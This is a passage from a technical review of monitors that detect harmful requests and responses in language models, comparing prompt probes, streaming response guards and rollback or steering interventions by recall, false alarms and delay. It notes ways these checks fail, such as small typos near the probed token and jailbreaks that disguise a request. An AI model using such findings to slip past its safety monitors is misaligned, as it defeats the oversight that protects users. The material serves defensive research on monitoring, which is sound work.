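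Doda presents the trajectory model as a diagnostic, not a finished monitor, and leaves testing it against adaptive attacks to future work. In these attacks, someone who knows about the monitor adjusts the prompt to evade it.

### Which last token?

Chat models expect a fixed template, so the system usually adds a few tokens after the user's message to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. A probe can read either the last token of the user's message or the last token of the template, and the two carry different information.

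Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, compared these positions on 15 models. They used 2,248 rewritten prompts and matched each monitor's false alarms to the number of harmless prompts that the model itself refused. The 23% that Latent Guard caught, against 32% for the models' refusals, came from reading the last token of the request. At the last template token, the same method with the same 200 training prompts caught 44%. It did worse than refusal on 13 of the 15 models at the first position, and better on 12 and worse on none at the second. (All three percentages are medians over the models.)

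The better result seems to come from reading the model's decision to refuse. To test this, Mishra and colleagues took pairs of models, A and B, and looked only at prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let *π*_AB be the AUROC with which the monitor on A predicts A's refusals on those prompts, and *π*_BA the same for B. Their measure is

Π_AB = *π*_AB + *π*_BA − 1

If both monitors scored only the content of the prompt, and did so in the same way, they would give the same scores while the two models made opposite decisions. Any success in predicting A's refusals would then be an equal failure in predicting B's, and Π_AB would be 0. (This Π is unrelated to Doda's projection.) For Latent Guard, the median was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 at the end of the template. For comparison, the probability that a model assigns to a refusal as its first word gave 0.45.

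A monitor that follows the refusal decision tends to miss the same harmful requests as the model. At the end of the template, Latent Guard flagged 94% of the harmful requests that the models refused and 18% of those counted as answered. Even the 18% overstates its value, because Mishra and colleagues identified refusals by searching for set phrases. An audit of 135 supposed answers to harmful requests found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals phrased differently. Much of the monitor's gain over refusal therefore reflects the weakness of the phrase search. The monitor is likely to add least on the few requests that the model answers in full, which determine the residual floor.

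More training data on harm did not solve the problem. At the end of the template, a linear probe caught 8.2 percentage points more than refusal did when trained on 100 examples per class, but 2.5 points fewer when trained on 2,000. The extra labels apparently made the probe rely less on the refusal signal that had produced its earlier advantage. At the end of the request, a linear probe trained on 2,000 examples per class caught 31.5%. A classifier trained on the same examples but given only a numerical summary of the text caught 32.7%, so the activations added little overall. Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model, caught 39.5%.

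Mishra and colleagues tested only probes that read one position at a time, so Doda's trajectory model could still do better than the language model's own refusals, though Doda did not compare the two. The matched thresholds depend on only about 24 flagged harmless prompts per model, so small differences between monitors are unreliable.

### Ordinary typos

The difficult prompts so far all came from people trying to evade or test a safeguard. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found in *Latent Undertow* that careless typing can also hide a harmful prompt from a probe. They trained a linear probe to read Llama-3.1-8B at the token that marks the end of the user's message, using 168,440 prompts from 29 public datasets. They made an average of 3.3 small edits to each test prompt, such as hitting a neighbouring key in the last word or ending a question with a full stop.

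At an FPR of 1%, recall fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so the probe missed more than five times as many malicious prompts. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. Resetting the threshold could not restore the original combination of recall and FPR. David and colleagues made the edits as a stress test and do not claim that real users make this exact mix of mistakes, but an attacker could make them on purpose without access to the model.

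The closer a typo is to the position the probe reads, the more it changes the activation vector there. In all three models measured, a typo turns the vector at its own token by 43° to 56° on average, but less than 15% of that change remains about ten tokens later. A typo ten tokens before the reading position turned the vector there by only 4.7°, while replacing a final question mark with a slash turned it by 26.4°. Two unrelated prompts differ by 34.6° on average, so one wrong character at the end can turn the vector about three quarters as far as a completely different prompt would.

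As in Doda's tests, a more powerful probe at the same position did not help. A small neural network lost 12.5 percentage points of recall, and the linear probe lost 12.0. Probes that combined all the tokens in the user's message lost no more than 0.5 points. One of them used the highest scores, a method that failed badly in Doda's test. It probably worked here because David and colleagues trained their probe with the maximum built in, while Doda applied it afterwards to a probe trained only on last tokens.

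Combining tokens helps less when typos appear throughout the prompt. With a typo in every second word, the probes that used the highest scores or learned which tokens to emphasise lost about 4 points of recall, and one that averaged over all tokens lost 16.8. Typos can also weaken the effect of the model's own training. Across both kinds of edit, the three models switched from refusing to complying on 15 of 294 malicious prompts.

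For systems that must read a single position, David and colleagues tried two fixes. The first, training the probe on text with typos, raised recall on the edited prompts from 85.4% to 93.8%. The second moves the reading position away from the typos by adding a fixed passage of about 30 tokens after the user's message. The system reads the probe at the end of the passage, then discards the passage, and the model answers from the original prompt. A probe trained at this position had a recall of 99.3% on clean prompts and 98.7% on edited ones. The extra text added less than 4 milliseconds for a single request.

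These percentages come from test prompts drawn from the same 29 datasets as the training prompts. When David and colleagues held out one dataset at a time and tested on it, the unfamiliar prompts reduced recall far more than typos did. On the seven held-out datasets that contained both malicious and harmless prompts, the probe caught an average of 38.9% of malicious prompts at an FPR of 1%, without typos. With the added passage, it caught 47.2%.

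## Monitors that read the response as it is written

A monitor that reads the response, unlike a probe of the prompt, gets its evidence one token at a time. An early alarm has to be based on an opening that could still lead to a refusal, but the user may read harmful text while the monitor waits for more evidence.

### Where harm first appears

In *Kelp*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a large language model to find the first harmful word in each sample. The first harmful token was among the first ten tokens in only 1.25% of the samples.

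A monitor that looked only for harmful text in those ten tokens could not have a recall much above 1.25%, or one response in 80. To do better, it would need other evidence, such as the user's prompt or signs that the model has started to comply. An alarm at this stage is therefore mostly a prediction that the response will become harmful, and it will be wrong whenever the model opens agreeably and then gives a harmless answer.

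Other counts seem to put the harm earlier. In *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026), the first unsafe sentence was the opening sentence in 91% of 813 annotated unsafe responses. The two findings are compatible, since an unsafe sentence usually starts with neutral words and can easily run past ten tokens. In the FineHarm dataset from *From Judgment to Interference*, harmful words are spread roughly evenly throughout the response, but that dataset uses a much broader rule, counting every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence as harmful. Where harm starts depends a good deal on who labels it and how.

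### Why training on complete responses is not enough

A guard model trained on complete responses learns from texts that contain all the evidence. While a response is being written, the guard has to classify fragments, which it never saw in training. It also classifies each response many times, and a few false positives are enough to stop a harmless answer.

*From Judgment to Interference* trained several guards on complete FineHarm responses, then measured how much worse they performed on responses that were still being written. On this growing text, an alarm required a set number of flagged tokens, between one and ten, chosen because it worked best on separate validation data.

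| Guard | Recall, complete text | FPR, complete text | Recall, growing text | FPR, growing text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 96.0% | 3.1% | 96.5% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 94.5% | 3.2% | 90.6% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98.3% | 1.9% | 98.7% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 6.7% | 98.4% | 36.8% |

Most of the damage is in false alarms. The data include jailbreaks, but these results do not separate them from plain requests.

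High recall alone on FineHarm is weak evidence that a monitor can recognize harmful responses, because nearly all the harmful responses in the dataset answer harmful prompts. A monitor that flagged every response to a harmful prompt, without reading the responses, would have a recall of 98.8% and an FPR of 37.5% on the full dataset. The 7B guard's results on growing text are very close to these figures, perhaps by coincidence.

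Li and colleagues tested the effect of training more cleanly by keeping the same network and changing only what it learned from. They used Qwen3-8B's responses to the prompts in WildGuardTest, a mixture of plain harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless prompts. When training corrected only the verdict on the last token, the network had an F1 of 0.84 on complete responses and 0.51 when a harmful verdict on any token counted as an alarm. With training designed for partial text, the two scores were 0.85 and 0.83.

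The mismatch can also delay alarms. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a guard that gives a verdict after each sentence. Trained only on complete responses, it flagged 53.9% of the harmful WildGuardTest responses after one sentence and 70.8% after four. Adding partial responses to the training data raised these figures to 83.5% and 92.6%. Yu and colleagues argue that the gain is not merely due to a shifted threshold, because it persists at later sentences. However, a lower threshold could produce the same pattern, and the two versions were not compared at the same false positive rate.

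Guards do not always get worse on partial text. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 and ran it after every ten tokens, its F1 on WildGuardTest rose from 0.83 on complete responses to 0.89. On the basic English part of S-Eval, a set of risky prompts, its F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.79.

### Counting harmful tokens

The Streaming Content Monitor (SCM), proposed in *From Judgment to Interference*, learns from a label on every token. To build its training dataset, FineHarm, the researchers took responses with known overall labels and had a language model label each sentence. They then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful tokens. Asking a strong language model to pick out harmful words directly had produced poor labels.

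SCM trains two scorers together. One scores each token as it arrives, and the other scores the complete response. An extra term ties them together with a rule: if the response is harmful, at least one token must be harmful. The training maximises

P(rule) = 1 − *c*_response + *c*_response · *c*_token

where *c*_response is the estimated probability that the complete response is harmful and *c*_token is the highest score of any token. If *c*_response is 0.9 and the highest token score is only 0.2, the rule holds with probability 0.28, so training pushes that token score up. In the 7B version, leaving out this term lowered recall from 97.2% to 92.4% and FPR from 2.3% to 0.7%.

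After training, the system discards the scorer that rates complete responses. It stops the output once *k* tokens have scored above the threshold. Raising *k* from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 and reduced recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. The count never resets, so a long harmless response has more chances to reach *k* than a short one.

The average stopping point of 18% comes from a skewed distribution. SCM stopped about half of the harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens and more than 80% within the first 30%. Harmful responses in FineHarm average about 416 words, so 18% is about 75 words, enough for the user to have read several sentences.

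FineHarm may also be easier to classify than real traffic. The researchers kept a harmful response only if at least one of its sentences was labeled harmful, and a harmless response only if none were. The harmful set shrank by 9% between collection and the final dataset, and the harmless set by 45%. This filter removes responses whose harm is implied across several innocent sentences, which a monitor is likely to miss. It also removes harmless responses that contain a suspicious sentence, which a monitor is likely to flag, so the 2.3% FPR is probably optimistic.

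### Learning from one label per response

Token labels are expensive, and Li and colleagues designed Kelp to work without them. Kelp reads the protected model's activations at a middle layer and compresses each vector. It then updates a memory *s*, which starts from a summary of the prompt:

*sₜ* ≈ (1 − *zₜ*) · *sₜ*₋₁ + *zₜ* · *ŝₜ*

Here *ŝₜ* is a new estimate based on the current token and the old memory, and *zₜ*, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the memory the new estimate replaces. A strong cue can overwrite the memory quickly, while a weak one barely changes it. Kelp then moves the memory slightly further in the direction of the latest change to anticipate rising risk. It computes a risk score from the memory at every token and adds less than 0.5 milliseconds per token.

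Each training response has a single label, harmful or harmless. Training pushes the scores of the last ten tokens towards that label and those of the first ten towards harmless. For the tokens in between, it penalises sudden jumps and drops in the risk score. Li and colleagues made the 1.25% count to check the assumption that openings are harmless, which nearly always holds in those data. But the training also pushes the monitor to score the first tokens as harmless in the few responses that are harmful from the start.

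On WildGuardTest, 16.5% of Qwen3-8B's responses were harmful. Li and colleagues replaced every response that Kelp flagged with a fixed refusal, which left 3.1% harmful when Kelp judged only the finished response and 2.0% when it could flag a response at any token. A fixed refusal is never harmful, so these figures are the residual floor for this set of prompts. They imply that judging at every token raised recall from about 81% to 88%. Together with the published F1 scores, they also imply that it raised the false positive rate from about 2% to 4.5%.

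The 2.0% figure leaves out some exposure because the test replaced the whole response after an alarm. A live user would already have read the text before the alarm, unless the system held it back.

Kelp's results on image jailbreaks are less impressive than they look. Li and colleagues tested it on MMSafetyBench and FigStep, where the attack relies on a picture, and its F1 was about 0.80 on both. But 110 of the 200 MMSafetyBench responses and 119 of the 200 FigStep responses were harmful, so a monitor that flagged every response would have an F1 of 0.7097 on MMSafetyBench and 0.7461 on FigStep. Two earlier probe methods had exactly these scores when any token could trigger an alarm, so they had apparently flagged every response. Kelp's F1 of 0.83 on WildGuardTest is much stronger evidence, because only 16% of the responses there were harmful and flagging all of them would give an F1 of 0.28.

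Token labels may not be necessary even on FineHarm. Kelp, trained there on response labels alone, had a recall of 99.1% and an FPR of 3.6%, compared with 97.2% and 2.3% for SCM. Their macro F1 scores were almost equal. But Kelp depends on the model it protects. A version for Qwen3-8B worked nearly as well when trained on responses from Qwen3-14B, but noticeably worse when trained on responses from Llama-3.1-8B.

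### Predicting where the response is going

SCM and Kelp estimate risk from the text so far, while Kavumba and colleagues trained StreamGuard to predict what is likely to come next. An opening that promises instructions for a weapon contains none yet, but most continuations would be harmful.

To make the training targets, they cut a response off at some token and had four language models write four continuations each. A guard model, Qwen3Guard, then scored every completed response between 0 and 1, and the average became the target for that point:

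*vₜ* = (1/16) · Σ score(prompt, response up to *t*, continuation *m*)

If the guard scores twelve of the sixteen continuations as 1 (harmful) and the other four as 0, the training target is the average, 0.75. A partial response containing only the word "The" gets a low target even if the original response became harmful, because most continuations would not. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are instead trained to predict the finished response's label from partial responses. StreamGuard reads only text, so it can protect a model whose activations are unavailable.

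The main timing test used the 813 unsafe responses from QwenGuardTest. An alarm counted as on time if it came by the end of the first unsafe sentence. Both systems raised an alarm only after two unsafe verdicts in a row. The last column gives the FPR on a different set, XSTest-Resp, which contains harmless responses that resemble unsafe ones.

| Monitor (8B versions) | On time | Late | Missed | FPR on XSTest-Resp |
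|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict setting | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, average of continuations | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, highest of continuations | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| StreamGuard, lowest of continuations | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

The last three rows differ only in how the training target combines the continuation scores. Training on the worst continuation makes the monitor act earlier and flag more harmless responses, and training on the best one does the reverse.

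Kavumba and colleagues also report an F1 of 97.5 for StreamGuard on this test. Every response in the test is unsafe, so precision is always 100% and the F1 depends only on recall, which was 95.1%. The figures pool all 813 responses, with no separate result for jailbreaks. On WildGuardTest, which does include jailbreaks, the gap was smaller, with an F1 of 77.8 for StreamGuard and 77.0 for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

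The predictions also depend on which models wrote the continuations. When Llama 3 8B alone wrote them, StreamGuard flagged 93.8% of the unsafe responses on time, compared with 85.9% when Qwen2.5 7B alone did. If the protected model complies more readily than the models that wrote the continuations, the targets will understate its risk. The targets will also omit any harm that the scoring guard fails to recognise.

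### Sentences or tokens

Qwen3Guard-Stream, trained to find the first token at which a response becomes unsafe, gives a verdict on every token. SentGuard gives a verdict only at the end of each sentence (a chunk of text between punctuation marks). Yu and colleagues argue that single tokens carry too little meaning for a stable verdict. They compared the two systems by how many harmful responses each had flagged after two and after six sentences. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses flagged at any point.

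| Test set | SentGuard: after 2 | after 6 | FPR | Qwen3Guard-Stream: after 2 | after 6 | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.5% | 93.2% | 7.9% | 76.6% | 89.4% | 10.8% |
| Safe-RLHF | 98.3% | 99.7% | 15.2% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 15.3% |
| XSTest | 92.3% | 100.0% | 4.6% | 89.7% | 94.9% | 3.8% |
| WildGuardTest | 88.7% | 94.4% | 4.5% | 52.8% | 67.3% | 4.0% |

The two systems are fairly close on the first three sets, which consist mainly of plain questions. The gap is widest on WildGuardTest, the set with jailbreaks, where Qwen3Guard-Stream had left a third of the harmful responses unflagged after six sentences. In the timing test above, it missed only 7.9% over complete responses. The Qwen3Guard-Stream figures in both tests come from developers of competing monitors.

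The two systems in the table also differ in their training data, so the table does not show that sentences are the better unit. Qwen3Guard-Gen, a related guard for complete responses, had no special training for partial text, but it flagged 71.5% of the harmful WildGuardTest responses within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.9% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.5, a strong general-purpose model given instructions but no training for the task, did worse, flagging 39.4% of the harmful responses within two sentences and wrongly flagging 16.3% of the harmless ones.

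Guards for complete responses have more trouble when the text includes the model's reasoning, which may discuss a harmful request at length before refusing it. Yu and colleagues built StreamSafe, a test set of responses that include reasoning, from simulated harmful queries and ordinary conversations. Qwen3Guard-Gen wrongly flagged 45.4% of the harmless responses and Llama Guard 3 flagged 59.4%, compared with 12.6% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. SentGuard flagged 89.8% of the harmful responses within two sentences, though training on the same kind of data gave it an advantage.

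The clearest practical difference is what the user sees. SentGuard's system buffers each sentence until the guard clears it, so the user never sees a sentence that triggers an alarm, but any earlier sentence that the guard wrongly cleared is already on the screen. Qwen3Guard-Stream needs two unsafe tokens in a row to trigger an alarm, and without a buffer the user has already seen everything before them. A token monitor could also use a buffer, so this advantage comes from buffering rather than from checking whole sentences.

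Holding text back for checking adds little delay. A SentGuard check takes 36 milliseconds on average, and the protected model writes the next sentence while the check runs. Yu and colleagues simulated responses with 16 sentences of about ten tokens each. Pausing the model for every check added 576 milliseconds, while running the checks as the model kept writing added 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens per second. The user still has to wait for the first sentence to be written and checked. At 20 tokens per second, writing ten tokens takes half a second before the first check can begin.

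These sentences are about as long as the ten-token opening in Kelp's count, yet SentGuard flagged 83.5% of the harmful WildGuardTest responses after one sentence. If explicit harm is as rare in those openings as Kelp's count suggests, most of these flags must depend on the prompt and on signs of compliance. The response then adds less independent evidence than the early flags might suggest, and a jailbreak that disguises the request could remove much of the evidence the monitor relies on.

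### Letting evidence build up

SCM's count and the rule requiring two verdicts in a row both keep a single odd token from stopping a response. A running average does the same more gradually. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one in a defence that has no harm classifier.

TERM measures how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens and compares this with the spread while the model was reading the prompt. It converts the difference into an activation *ηₜ* between 0 and 1, and updates a running score:

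*Cₜ* = *ρCₜ*₋₁ + (1 − *ρ*)*ηₜ*

The value of *ρ* sets how long past evidence counts. If the score starts at zero and *ηₜ* rises to 0.8 and stays there, the score after *t* tokens is 0.8 · (1 − *ρᵗ*). It reaches 0.5 after two tokens when *ρ* is 0.5, ten when *ρ* is 0.9, and 49 when *ρ* is 0.98. A single token with *ηₜ* = 1 raises a score of zero by 0.5 when *ρ* is 0.5, but by only 0.02 when *ρ* is 0.98. A higher *ρ* therefore makes the score less sensitive to brief spikes, but lets more text through before the monitor reacts to a lasting change.

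In TERM, the running score continuously sets how strongly the system alters the model's activations, with no alarm threshold. Dang and colleagues tested it on seven families of jailbreaks and report how often the attacks failed, which measures the whole defence rather than the monitor's recall. On Llama-3.1-8B, the failure rate rose from 38.1% without the defence to 97.0% with it, while the model refused an average of 1.4% of harmless requests across two sets that invite needless refusals. The running average helped almost entirely by reducing these refusals. Without it, attacks still failed 94.0% of the time, but the model refused 83.4% of the harmless requests.

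The attention signal is weak evidence that a response is harmful. Dang and colleagues report that it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of nearly 1.0 at the best layers, but the harmless prompts were school mathematics problems. They describe the running score as a control signal rather than a label of harm, and leave adaptive and multi-turn attacks to future work.

### What an average stopping time can hide

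A response that the monitor never flags has no stopping point. If the average stopping point leaves out such responses, a monitor that catches only the easy cases can appear fast. The table shows two hypothetical monitors, each tested on 100 harmful responses of 200 tokens.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged after 20 tokens | 60 | 60 |
| Flagged after 80 tokens | 0 | 35 |
| Never flagged | 40 | 5 |
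| Average stop, flagged responses only | 20 tokens (10%) | 42 tokens (21%) |
| Average text released, all responses | 92 tokens | 50 tokens |

Monitor A lets through nearly twice as much text as Monitor B, although its average detection delay makes it seem twice as fast. Monitor B is just as quick on the 60 easy responses, and its average delay is longer only because it also catches 35 harder ones.

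Leaving missed responses out of the average matters more when recall is lower. SCM's 7B version missed 2.8% of the harmful FineHarm responses, so even if its 18% average leaves them out, counting each as a complete response would raise it only to about 20%. Yu and colleagues report that SentGuard needed 4.7% of the tokens on average before its decision on WildGuardTest, but after six sentences it had still not flagged 5.6% of the harmful responses. If it never flagged them and the average counted each as a complete response, the average would be at least 5.6%, higher than the reported 4.7%. Either SentGuard caught some of them later or the average leaves out the misses.

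The tables from Kavumba and colleagues and from Yu and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the share of all harmful responses flagged by a given point. A miss lowers that share, and the choice of average cannot hide it.

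## Rollback and activation editing after an alarm

A refusal triggered by a false alarm leaves the user without an answer. If the system instead rewrites a few dozen tokens or adjusts the model's activations after an alarm, a harmless request may still get a good answer, so the operator can accept more false alarms and make the monitor more sensitive.

### How the cost of a false alarm sets the threshold

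Suppose the monitor's score is an accurate probability *p* that the response will be harmful. Let *H* be the cost of a harmful answer, *F* the cost of intervening on a harmless one, and *e*, as before, the share of alarms for which the intervention works. Without an alarm, the expected cost is *pH*. With an alarm, it is *p*(1 − *e*)*H* + (1 − *p*)*F*. The alarm is worth raising when

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *eH*)

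If a harmful answer is 100 times as bad as a needless refusal, and refusals always work, the system should act once *p* passes 1.0%. For an intervention that works 60% of the time and, when needless, is a tenth as bad as a needless refusal, the threshold falls to 0.17%. With the same success rate, an intervention as bad as a needless refusal would raise the threshold to 1.6%. A mild intervention therefore justifies a sensitive monitor only if it also prevents a fair amount of harm. Few monitors produce accurate probabilities, and *H* is a matter of judgment, so the formula is more useful for deciding whether to raise or lower a threshold than for setting its value.

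### Rolling back and writing again

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, describe a system that can take back text before the user sees it:

1. The model writes into a buffer that holds its latest 40 tokens. The user sees only the text that has already left the buffer.
2. After every 20 new tokens, a guard model judges the request together with the whole response so far, including the buffer.
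3. If the guard raises an alarm, the system deletes the buffer and returns the model to its state 40 tokens earlier.
4. The model fills the buffer again under an intervention.
5. The guard checks the new text. If it is still unsafe, the system tries again, up to five times in the main test. After that, it lets the response continue anyway.

The simplest intervention is to sample again, which may give a better result. Contrastive decoding uses a second, uncensored model instructed to comply with everything. At each step, it subtracts *α* times that model's token scores from the protected model's scores, which makes the tokens that the uncensored model favours less likely. In introspection, the model writes a short criticism of its own response, which is added to the new buffer, and the model continues from there.

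Hu and colleagues tested these on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with BeaverTails prompts. Without intervention, 12.28% of responses were harmful. In the table, quality is the weighted win rate against GPT-4o's responses, as judged by GPT-4o. The wait is the first buffer plus one more for each rollback.

| Intervention | Harmful responses | Quality | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding on every token (*α* = 1) | 6.55% | 0.01 | |
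| Rollback, sampling again | 10.06% | 58.34 | 66.15 tokens |
| Rollback, contrastive decoding (*α* = 1) | 4.57% | 49.63 | 57.71 tokens |
| The same, with no checks after the first alarm | 3.54% | 45.41 | 39.91 tokens |
| Rollback, introspection | 4.53% | 55.95 | 57.06 tokens |

Contrastive decoding on every token ruined the responses, but it was usable when the system applied it only to the stretches the guard flagged. After a false alarm, sampling again probably inconveniences a harmless user least, because they wait for another 40 tokens and get a similar answer. But sampling again prevented only about 18% of the harmful responses, while introspection prevented about 63%.

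Besides delaying the response, introspection can leave a visible apology in it. This happens in all three examples that Hu and colleagues published, although they describe the process as invisible. The apology often appears in the middle of a sentence, and one response contains three. After a false alarm, the user would read an apology for harmless text that is no longer on the screen.

### Stopping the checks after the first alarm

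The variant in the fourth row of the table uses fewer guard checks. It checks the response normally until the first alarm, rolls back once, and then applies contrastive decoding to everything that follows, without checking again. At full strength, this lowered the harmful response rate from 4.57% to 3.54% and reduced quality by 4.2 points.

At lower intervention strengths, the full version was safer. At *α* = 0.75, for example, 7.32% of its responses were harmful, compared with 9.57% for the single-intervention variant. The variant makes no later checks, so its one intervention must be strong enough to keep the rest of the response safe.

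A false alarm also does more harm in the variant. It changes the rest of the answer, using a method that reduced quality almost to zero when applied from the start, whereas in the full version it affects only one buffer unless the guard raises another alarm. By the formula above, the variant should have a stricter threshold than the full version, at least at high strength.

The variant's reported average wait of 39.91 tokens seems to leave out the wait for rollback. If every response fills the 40-token buffer, even one rollback in the test set should raise the average above 40 tokens.

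Hu and colleagues also compared larger buffers with more attempts. With a 20-token buffer, adding attempts lowered the harmful response rate only to about 4.5%. Larger buffers with a single attempt lowered it to about 1.0%, probably because the system could return to a point before the response went wrong, and the average wait was about 120 tokens. Even with the largest buffer tested, 60 tokens, that wait amounts to an average of one rollback per response, compared with 0.43 for introspection in the main test.

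### Steering only when the prompt meets a condition

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduced CAST, which checks the prompt once and then steers either the whole response or none of it. CAST uses two vectors. The condition vector *c* separates activations on harmful prompts from activations on harmless ones, and the behaviour vector separates refusals from compliant answers. CAST measures the similarity between the prompt's activation and its projection onto *c*, and compares it with a threshold *θ*. If the similarity is on the required side of *θ*, which is above it for some models and below it for others, the system adds a multiple of the behaviour vector in the chosen layers at every later step, as Bosco and Srinivasan's gate does with its refusal direction. Lee and colleagues searched for the layer, direction and threshold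 that gave the best F1 on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. This method ignores how rare harmful requests are and how much harm a needless refusal does. They show that changing *θ* loosens or tightens the gate, but they did not look for the best setting for a particular use.

They also ran the same steering on every prompt, which helps to separate missed detections from failed steering. These are the refusal rates for three of their seven models:

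| Model | Harmful, no steering | Harmful, always steered | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, always steered | Harmless, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 98.0% | 83.3% | 91.8% | 2.4% |
| Danube 3 Chat | 46.2% | 77.1% | 69.8% | 46.0% | 1.8% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7% | 84.4% | 86.7% | 80.6% | 3.2% |

Hermes refused all but 2.0% of the harmful prompts under constant steering and all but 16.7% under CAST, so most of CAST's failures on Hermes seem to be prompts that did not meet the condition. Danube failed to refuse 22.9% even under constant steering, so a perfect condition could have fixed only about a quarter of CAST's failures on that model. The comparison is approximate, since CAST produced slightly more refusals on Qwen than constant steering did.

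The harmless prompts in this test were ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones came from the same 45 categories that Lee and colleagues used to build the condition. Results would probably be worse on jailbreaks and borderline questions.

Steering can aim for more than refusal. *ALTSTEER (2026)* also steers the model towards a constructive alternative, which might frustrate users less than a plain refusal when the alarm is false.

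### Editing tokens linked to harm

CAST makes one decision for the whole response, while *TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes one for every token. Garg and colleagues first train a codebook of 800 vectors on a model's activations. As the model writes, the system assigns each token's activation to the nearest vector, which they call the token's concept. A concept is a recurring pattern in the activations and need not match an idea that people would recognise. When they had another language model name the concepts for Qwen3-8B, it produced consistent names for 422 of the 800.

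To decide which concepts are linked to harm, they count the training responses in which each one appears. If *n* responses contain a concept, *m* of those are harmful, and *q* is the overall share of harmful responses, the estimate is

(*m* + 10*q*) ÷ (*n* + 10)

The added tens keep the estimate for a rare concept close to the average. A concept counts as harmful if its estimate is above *q*. For example, if a third of all training responses are harmful and 60 of the 90 responses in which a concept appears are harmful, its estimate is 0.63, so it counts as harmful.

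The system pairs each harmful concept with the benign concept whose average activation is closest. When a token belongs to a harmful concept, the system rotates the token's activation part of the way towards the direction that leads from the harmful average to the benign one, without changing the activation's length. The rotation is larger for concepts more strongly linked to harm. The edited activation then influences the choice of the next token. *GAPS* (Haider, 2026) is even more selective, steering only the neurons whose current activation fits the unwanted concept better than the wanted one.

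TRACE also has a detector that uses the same codebook, but the system edits any token assigned a harmful concept, whatever the detector's score. This trigger is very sensitive. On Qwen3-8B with WildGuard prompts, the system edited 283 of 284 harmful responses and 1,081 of 1,441 safe ones. The detector flagged only 65 of the safe responses.

Editing those 1,081 responses raised the refusal rate on safe responses only from 24.8% to 25.4%. If each had become a refusal instead, the system would have been unusable. This is the clearest case here of a mild intervention making a very sensitive trigger practical.

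The edits still lower the quality of some safe responses, an effect the refusal rate does not measure. Of 200 safe validation responses, 11 newly failed a basic text-quality check after editing on Qwen3-8B, 16 on Llama-3.1-8B and 26 on InternLM3-8B, all with WildGuard data.

### TRACE and CAST on the same prompts

Garg and colleagues compared several interventions on the same test data. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B with WildGuard prompts:

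| Intervention | ASR | Refusals where the original response was safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 30.7% |
| Refusal steering on every prompt | 0.0% | 31.0% → 92.7% |
| CAST | 70.9% | 30.5% → 42.7% |
| Self-Reminder | 59.2% | 30.9% → 35.6% |
| TRACE | 59.2% | 30.7% → 31.3% |

The ASR column covers only prompts that had produced a harmful response in the original dataset, which is why it starts so high. A classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark for harmful requests, labeled the new responses. Self-Reminder adds text before and after the request telling the model to behave responsibly, and uses no monitor or edits inside the model. It did as well as TRACE on ASR but led to a few more refusals.

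Some of TRACE's reduction may come from damaged text. Garg and colleagues wanted an average of at least 50% of the three-word sequences in an edited harmful response to be distinct. In this setting the validation average was 39%, so the text was highly repetitive. A repetitive response may no longer count as harmful even if the model has not turned to safer content.

The last column can penalize CAST for refusing harmful prompts. It covers prompts whose original response was safe, even if the prompt itself was harmful. If the model first gave a harmless, evasive answer to a harmful request and CAST made it refuse, the table counts that as an extra refusal. Garg and colleagues also trained TRACE separately on WildGuard data but ran CAST with its released data and code. On the other two models with WildGuard prompts, CAST had a lower ASR than TRACE (27.8% against 30.6% on Qwen3, and 29.7% against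 43.5% on InternLM3), but it roughly doubled the refusals in the last column.

### TRACE's detector against Kelp

The detector reads each token's activation and concept, and estimates a probability *qₜ* that the response turns harmful at that token. It combines these into a running risk:

*Rₜ* = 1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂) … (1 − *qₜ*)

This risk can only rise as the response gets longer. If every token had a *qₜ* of 0.02, the total would pass 0.5 after 35 tokens, so a long harmless response can trigger an alarm because many small risks accumulate.

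Garg and colleagues compared TRACE with their own version of Kelp, the streaming monitor that updates a memory at each token. With InternLM3-8B and WildGuard prompts, TRACE caught 87.0% of the 239 harmful responses and Kelp caught 82.4%, a difference of 11 responses. TRACE also had a higher false positive rate, 8.1% against 6.7%. Among the responses each monitor caught, the median alarm came after 17.0% of the response for TRACE and 10.8% for Kelp.

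The higher recall largely reflects the threshold. When Garg and colleagues set both thresholds for a false positive rate of at most 5% on validation data, recall was almost the same, and the median alarm came after 27.9% of the response for TRACE and 3.7% for Kelp. TRACE had a higher F1 during generation in the other five combinations of model and dataset. The concepts seem to add little to detection. On Qwen3-8B with WildGuard prompts, a detector without them had an F1 of 0.844, compared with 0.837 for the full version.

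### Missed detections and failed interventions

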